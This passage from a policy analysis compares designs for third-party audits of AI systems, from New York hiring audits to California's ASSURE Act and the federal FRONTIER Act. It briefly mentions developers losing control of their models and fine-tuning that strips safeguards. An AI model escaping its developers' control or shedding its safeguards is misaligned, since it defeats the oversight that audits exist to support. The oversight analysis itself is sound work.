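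None of these duties took effect. After objections from technology companies and from the governor who had signed the law, the Colorado legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027, which keeps notices, explanations and human review but drops the yearly impact assessments. Colorado's experience is evidence that a broad duty on deployers is hard to keep in force, since it gives thousands of businesses a reason to oppose it. Because the assessments were never required, the case doesn't show whether they work.

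### What a fuller audit would need

New York's auditors had a formula to apply but no agreed method for the rest of the audit. For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked 15 practitioners and experts what the profession lacked. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each is necessary and how to apply it.

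They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted them because they would make audits more consistent and specify what auditors should cover. Others had found that standards narrowed audits in practice, which is plausible given that audits in New York often measured only the impact ratio. Most supported some kind of certificate for auditors, but they disagreed about who should issue it and doubted that it alone would solve the profession's problems.

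Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have built a broader process, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They first set out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. They then interview everyone from managers and developers to users and the people affected, and examine the data, models and test results. Finally, they use a scoring guide to compare their findings with good practice, and recommend improvements in a report.

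The team tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The process revealed problems specific to each system, and six outside experts thought the approach was sound and usable. This evidence is encouraging but very early, because the team tested its own method on only two systems and hasn't yet shown that following the recommendations leads to better decisions about housing.

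The process also relies on people answering questions candidly. Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" partly because they want the process to be constructive and potentially voluntary. An employer who expects a fine or a lawsuit may be much less forthcoming, so results from willing organisations probably overstate what a compulsory version could find.

### What would go wrong at a frontier developer

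Of the problems seen in New York, vague coverage is the one frontier audits are most likely to avoid. An employer in New York can escape an audit by giving a recruiter's opinion slightly more weight, but a company can't escape the Illinois audit that way. There are also few enough large developers that the attorney general would notice if one had no audit. However, a developer can still leave models out through its own framework, so it has some of the discretion that New York gives employers.

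Auditors should also have better access at frontier developers. The supermarket has to get data from a seller, which may in turn depend on a chatbot company. A frontier developer owns its models and records, and the Illinois law requires it to share what the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor may still not know what to ask for, whereas New York's auditors could name the data they were missing.

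The lack of a standard is as serious a problem at the frontier, and perhaps a worse one. New York's auditors could in principle all calculate the same ratio, yet Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. The auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison. If auditors can't apply a one-line formula consistently, they are unlikely to agree on whether a developer adequately protects its models from theft. Checking a company only against its own framework avoids that disagreement but repeats the weakness of the platform audits.

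Companies paying their own auditors is a problem everywhere. *Going pro?* defines a third-party auditor as one that has no contract with the company it examines, and an auditor with such a contract as a second party. By that definition, most of the "independent" audits in New York, in Illinois and under the EU's platform law would be second-party audits.

The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became much more accurate. Because the experiment made these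 changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

A frontier auditor could face even stronger pressure to please clients than those in New York. A specialist group with three developers as clients would lose a third of its audit income if it offended one, while a firm with 200 employers as clients would lose very little. The shortage of specialists gives frontier auditors some protection, since a developer that dismissed a strict auditor might struggle to find another, but that protection would weaken as more firms entered the market. Some New York auditors also told Groves and colleagues that advising clients paid better than auditing them, and frontier auditors who also sell advice would have the same reason to keep clients happy.

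If enforcement is weak in Illinois, it will probably be weak in a different way than in New York. Illinois officials won't need a telephone line to find out which developers lack an audit, and the maximum fines are far larger. But they will have to judge whether a long, technical and partly redacted report describes a thorough audit. New York's officials only had to check a table of ratios and a few other published facts, and they found one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

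## Ways to design audits that cover more systems

Few people in this debate want only one kind of audit. Even Brundage and colleagues want checks on particular high-risk uses alongside frontier audits. McDermid and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think that work on models and on systems in use could improve each other. For example, someone who understands the limits of a language model could better assess a ship that uses one to plan its voyages. The expert report that Newsom requested also allows for several laws with different triggers.

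OpenAI holds a narrower version of this view. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argued that frontier safety rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". In the same post, Lehane endorsed SB 1119, a California bill to require independent audits of companion chatbots for children and teenagers. That requirement depends on what the product does and who uses it, so it could apply to a small company with a cheap model. But Lehane didn't call for audits of hiring filters or benefit-fraud scores.

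People who want both layers can therefore still disagree about how many systems the second should cover. They also have to stop auditors from spending most of their time on harmless systems.

### Seven systems and six triggers

The table applies six triggers to seven systems. The compute and revenue figures come from the US state laws, the one-year lag from Brundage and colleagues, and the number of users from the EU's Digital Services Act. The model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is hypothetical. It performs almost as well as the best models, and its developer has $200 million in revenue and five million users. The five narrower systems resemble Stable Diffusion, the supermarket's hiring tool, Epic's sepsis model, Evo 2 and the Dutch tax authority's model.

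| System | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Within a year of the best model | Revenue above $500 million | 45 million monthly users | High-stakes use | Reported incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when someone uses it for such decisions | Often |
| Model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No | Only when someone uses it for such decisions | Sometimes |
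| Open image generator | No | No | No | Unknown, since nobody counts the copies | No | Rarely traced to the model |
| Hiring filter | No | No | Only through a large employer | No | Yes | Rarely, since applicants can't see the fault |
| Hospital predictor | No | No | Only if the seller or hospital is large | No | Yes | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Biological-design model | No | No | No | No | No | Only after the harm |
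| Benefit-fraud score | No | No | No, since an agency has a budget instead | No | Yes | Yes, but perhaps years late |

The compute trigger covers one of the seven systems. Lowering its threshold to 10^25 FLOP would add only the second model. The high-stakes use trigger covers the three systems that make predictions about people. Combining high-stakes use with general capability covers five of the seven, and no other pair covers as many unless it includes a trigger that applies only after harm has occurred.

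Neither covers the image generator or the biological model. To cover them, a legislature would need to name particular dangerous abilities, such as making sexual images of real people, or particular training data, such as the genomes of human viruses. A reported incident could trigger an audit of any of the seven, but that would be too late to prevent a pandemic, and a hospital error that no one notices might never be reported.

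Revenue and user numbers add little to this coverage. They are more useful for judging which companies can pay for an audit and which audits should come first.

### Several triggers, several depths

If meeting any one of several triggers is enough to require an audit, adding a trigger can only reduce the number of dangerous systems missed and increase the number of harmless ones audited. Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems are dangerous. One trigger selects 40 dangerous systems and 200 harmless ones. A second selects 40 dangerous systems, including ten that the first also selects, and 500 different harmless ones. Adding the second trigger to the first reduces the number of dangerous systems missed from 60 to 30, but increases the number of harmless systems audited from 200 to 700.

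Evasion also becomes harder, because a company that reduces its training compute can still be selected for an audit based on its test scores. The drawbacks are that the regulator has to collect several kinds of information and companies find it harder to predict whether they will need an audit.

The EU already combines compute with other criteria to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold based on its test results, training data and number of users. The AI Act presumes that a model has wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of designated models must evaluate them and report incidents, but the Act itself doesn't require a yearly independent audit.

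A legislature can set more audit triggers if each one leads first to a short check instead of a full audit. In the example above, the two triggers together catch 770 systems, and full audits at one auditor-month each would take 770 auditor-months. Suppose instead that every system first gets a two-day check, which takes a tenth of an auditor-month. The check clears 90% of the harmless systems but also mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. The checks take 77 auditor-months and leave 133 systems for full audits, for a total of 210 auditor-months. The regulator saves 560 auditor-months but misses seven more dangerous systems.

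A short check may not be that accurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, or to predict how people will use a system in different settings. Checking a system's intended use and possible harm is probably more dependable than quickly testing the model.

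Canada's federal government does something similar for its own automated decisions. A department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The lowest level requires no review by outside experts, the middle two require review by at least one qualified expert, and the highest requires at least two. Because the department answers the questions about its own system, an official who wants to avoid a review can describe the consequences as minor. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the answers and rechecking some of them.

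Regulators can also combine a broad trigger with exemptions. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. This would be useful for a model like the larger Llama 3, which is now far behind the best models but will stay above the EU's compute threshold. The regulator should still check for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before granting an exemption.

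A fast exemption needs a rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. Automatically exempting a company after 30 days of silence would reward companies for flooding the regulator with applications, while barring the company from selling its product would hurt honest small companies most. A reasonable compromise is to let the company keep operating while it waits, but leave its audit date unchanged unless the regulator grants the exemption.

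Companies could also obtain an exemption for one use of a system and then put the system to another. The maker of a tool that sorts CVs alphabetically might truthfully call it harmless, then later add a feature that scores applicants. An exemption should therefore name the use it covers and end when that use changes.

### High-stakes uses and large numbers of people

A duty tied to high-stakes use works best when the law lists particular decisions, as California's law on dismissals does. New York's experience suggests that the weak point of such a law is its definition of "use", since employers can claim to give the software too little weight for the law to apply. A stricter law could apply whenever the decision-maker sees a score or ranking, whatever weight they claim to give it. This would cover far more employers, including some that barely look at the software, so it makes sense only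 with a cheap first check.

The law must also specify who arranges the audit. The seller of a hiring tool has the data and can fix the software, but the employer sets the cut-off score. Nobody checks that score if only the seller has a duty to audit, while an employer with sole responsibility depends on a seller that may refuse to share its data. Giving each company a duty to audit the part it controls avoids both problems, although they can then blame each other when something goes wrong.

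A threshold based on the number of users is easy to state but can be hard to measure. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, had about 83 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that only about 31 million should count under the Digital Services Act, because the act covers platforms for other sellers and Zalando also sells its own goods. It estimated the lower figure from the other sellers' share of its sales. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products. A company with several brands might also try to count each brand's users separately.

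For the systems that critics worry about most, audit thresholds should count the people a system scores rather than its users. At a supermarket chain, 50 recruiters may use a hiring tool that scores 200,000 applicants a year. A threshold of 100,000 people scored a year would cover the tool, while almost any threshold based on users would miss it. Deployers generally have records of how many people they score, since the software must process each applicant.

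The number of people affected shouldn't be the only trigger for an audit. A tool that helps a court decide prison sentences might score only 2,000 people a year, but each of them has a great deal to lose.

### Incidents and random checks

Audits triggered by an incident cost little in years when nothing goes wrong, and the auditor knows what to look for. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, combined them with audits every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a federal official could order an additional audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. Auditors might also have to submit a supplemental report if a model showed unexpected capabilities that cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding. These additional audits and reports are a sensible way to keep a yearly or half-yearly audit from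 going out of date soon after it ends.

Companies can avoid such a trigger by not reporting an incident, or by arguing that it falls outside the definition. A law could make this harder by letting employees, customers and the people affected file reports, but a regulator that acted on every report would soon be overwhelmed. If millions of ChatGPT conversations about self-harm really went badly in a year, nobody could audit the product after each one. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that California has to make under SB 53. One simple rule would be to audit a product once for each new pattern of harm.

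One incident should also lead to checks at every organisation that uses the same software. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators grounded the rest of the fleet. Similarly, if an auditor finds that a software fault makes one employer's hiring tool discriminate, the other employers who bought the tool need to know.

Random checks can find harms that nobody reports. Deployers would enter their systems in a public register, and the regulator would check a random sample each year. The EU's AI Act already provides for a database in which providers must enter most high-risk systems, but only public-sector deployers must register their use of them. The database would therefore list the seller of the hiring tool but not the supermarket that uses it.

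Suppose a register contains 20,000 systems and the regulator can pay for 400 audits a year. If it picks systems at random, each has a 2% chance of being audited that year. An employer that saves $50,000 by not testing its tool properly would then have to face a fine of at least $2.5 million before the risk outweighs the saving. If the regulator instead reserves half of the audits for the 1,000 systems with the most serious consequences, each of those has a 20% chance of an audit, and the fine needed for deterrence falls to $250,000. The other 19,000 systems still have about a 1% chance.

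Good evidence from workplace safety shows that random inspections can prevent harm. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. The inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4%, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs. Those inspectors could order employers to correct hazards, so an AI audit that only publishes its results might do much less.

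Random audits would also provide an estimate of how common serious faults are, which incident databases can't. If 40 of 400 systems drawn from the register with equal probability had a serious fault, the true share among all registered systems would probably be between 7% and 13%. No legislature has an estimate like that for any kind of deployed AI. This seems to be the best reason to include some random audits in any scheme, even if most audits go to systems that look risky.

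If a lottery selects which AI systems on a register are audited, a company's main way to avoid an audit is to leave its system off the register. Penalties for this help only if someone notices the omission, so the register should be easy for job applicants, journalists and competitors to search. Banks and hospitals could also refuse to buy unregistered systems.

### Buyers and insurers

Public buyers can require an audit in their contracts without a new law. California now requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop. The state also gives its agencies access to Anthropic's Claude, so a purchasing rule can cover a frontier developer as well as the seller of a small prediction tool.

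Audit requirements in government purchasing rules would miss systems that governments build themselves. The Dutch tax authority built its own model and Australian officials designed Robodebt, so neither system had a supplier to audit. Governments would need to apply the same rule to these systems too. A buyer in a hurry can also waive the requirement, and a supplier can have one version of its product audited and sell another to private customers.

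Small suppliers may find a separate audit for each contract too expensive. The US government tries to avoid this problem in cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine a service once and many agencies can rely on the result. Suppliers still often complain about the cost and the delay.

Insurers have long inspected what they insure. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, now offers insurance for AI agents and audits against its own standard. An insurer has a direct reason to want an accurate audit, unlike an auditor who wants repeat business from the client.

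But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. A rejected applicant who never learns that software discriminated against her will never sue, so her loss costs the insurer nothing. Many public agencies cover their own losses instead of buying insurance. And no insurer could pay for a pandemic. Insurance seems most promising for harms that victims notice and can put a price on, and that insurers can afford to cover, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

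### Reusing an upstream audit

Auditors can cover more systems by auditing a shared tool once and then checking only how each customer uses it. Suppose 200 employers use the same hiring tool. If a full audit takes one auditor-month, auditing every employer in full takes 200 auditor-months. If one auditor instead spends four months on the tool itself, and others spend a tenth of a month at each employer checking the cut-off, the job descriptions and the actual pass rates, the total is 24 auditor-months. Similarly, one audit of a chatbot model could supply evidence for thousands of products built on it.

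Accountants already share audits in this way. A supplier that processes other companies' payrolls or stores their data can commission what US accountants call a SOC report. The auditor describes the supplier's controls, tests them and lists the controls that customers must operate themselves. A customer's auditor can then rely on the report for the supplier's controls and check the rest. The report also gives the period it covers, so the customer's auditor knows when it is out of date.

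An AI audit report that others could reuse would have to state the exact version of the model, the uses and languages tested, the tests the model failed, and what the customer must still check. For example, the auditor might find that a model ranks CVs fairly when names are removed, and tell sellers that the finding doesn't hold if they leave the names in. Without such conditions, "audited" becomes an advertising claim. Since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, a seller that trains the model further should lose the right to rely on the report, at least until someone repeats the relevant tests.

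The audits planned in Illinois will be of little use to a hiring tool's auditor, because they don't have to examine bias and the auditor would see only the redacted copy. Sharing the full report with downstream auditors under a confidentiality agreement would help, but a developer that supplies thousands of companies may not want so many people to read about its weaknesses.

### California's auditor registry

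Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Their sponsors, Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had announced in June that they were amending the two bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for organisations that assess AI systems and models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity.

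The two laws determine who may perform audits and leave it to other laws to require them, which makes them a natural base for a two-layer system. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform on an AI system or model. The final definition is looser and may also include some checks that no statute requires.

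If one registry covers both kinds of audit, a customer might take registration as proof that an auditor can do either, even though an expert in employment statistics and an expert in securing models against theft share few skills. The agency could reduce this risk by registering auditors for particular kinds of work, much as a medical board recognises specialities.

The Business Software Alliance's worry about diverging standards is reasonable. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, a year before California's registry must open, and Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to study whether to license auditors too. A company that operates in all three states could face three sets of rules about who may audit it. But a state that waits for common standards could wait for years, as the EU's long delay over technical standards suggests. California could reduce the problem by accepting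 auditors whom another state has approved under similar rules.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI would still prefer federal rules because Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to very sensitive information. OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills it now backs, a change Lehane attributed to the recent jump in what its models can do. A large developer also has a commercial reason to want one set of auditors and one set of rules. That doesn't make the laws worse, but it makes OpenAI's support weak evidence that they will be demanding.

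### Evaluators inside the companies

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to strengthen SB 53. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development.

The ASSURE Act would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). It would define a "large" frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026), which is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

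Together, these changes would make it much harder for a rich company to avoid coverage by using efficient methods. The bill would cover the table's model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP but none of the five narrower systems, so it would widen the frontier layer without adding a second layer for them.

The bill would require each large developer to accept state-assigned evaluators who work inside the company, instead of choosing and paying for a yearly audit. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company addresses one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois law, and the pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests this could make a large difference. Year-round evaluators can also see models before release. The bill would also require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which is when outsiders know the least.

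Evaluators who stay at one company for a long time can become too deferential to it. US bank regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks for decades. After the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. California could rotate its evaluators, but each new team would need months to learn how the company works. The state would also have to compete for staff with the same companies, which would pay them much more.

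AB 1 also responds to the doubts about whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported under SB 53. It would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent cases in which developers lost control of their models. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or an hour if lives were in imminent danger. The state's emergency services office could then issue emergency orders. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these could include suspending a model's training, use or release.

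A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and to have the figures independently verified. Checking how a company used its chips is much more like ordinary accounting than judging a model's safety is, so more auditors could probably do it. But a company could inflate the share it reports for reducing risks by relabelling general research.

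Mowshowitz endorsed both bills, and California's attorney general is sponsoring them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if the bills pass, a new governor will decide whether to sign them.

### The federal bills

The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, but its drafters turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on July 23, 2026.

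The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the limit to general-purpose models. It then sets two depths of audit according to the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois.
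- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

Assessing whether the safeguards are good enough goes well beyond the Illinois law. But the bill bases the depth of the audit on revenue, which is only loosely related to risk. A company that raised $15 billion and spent it all on a powerful model, but sold almost nothing, would need neither kind of audit.

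The standard for "adequate" is also unusual, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This means a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Experienced forecasters disagree widely about the risk, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The bill's rules for the assessors are better designed. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This gives assessors a reason to report problems, though they may report too many. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses organisations to judge whether safeguards are acceptable instead of fixing detailed technical standards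 in law, so the methods can change as the models do.

The bill is much less flexible about which companies it covers. An official at the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years in light of efficiency gains, but could only raise them, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold. The drafters seem to have worried mainly about covering too many harmless companies. Letting the official lower the thresholds too would have no downside, and Congress wouldn't have to change the law each time training methods improved.

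OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

The federal proposals would also affect the second layer by limiting what states can do. BillTrack50 describes the FRONTIER Act as overriding state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for audits, transparency about risks and incident reports, while leaving states their powers to protect consumers and minors. The earlier draft would similarly have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of models for three years, but spared laws on how people use them. AB 1 and the Illinois audits would probably be at risk under either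 version, while New York City's hiring audits and an audit duty for children's chatbots would have a much better chance of surviving.

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws don't neatly separate development from use. A state that required the seller of a hiring tool to retrain its model after a bad audit might be regulating both. Courts would have to decide such cases, and companies could delay an audit for years by arguing that federal law overrides the state's requirement. Congress could avoid much of this by stating that states may require audits of systems that help decide on jobs, health care, benefits and similar matters, including tests of the models inside them.
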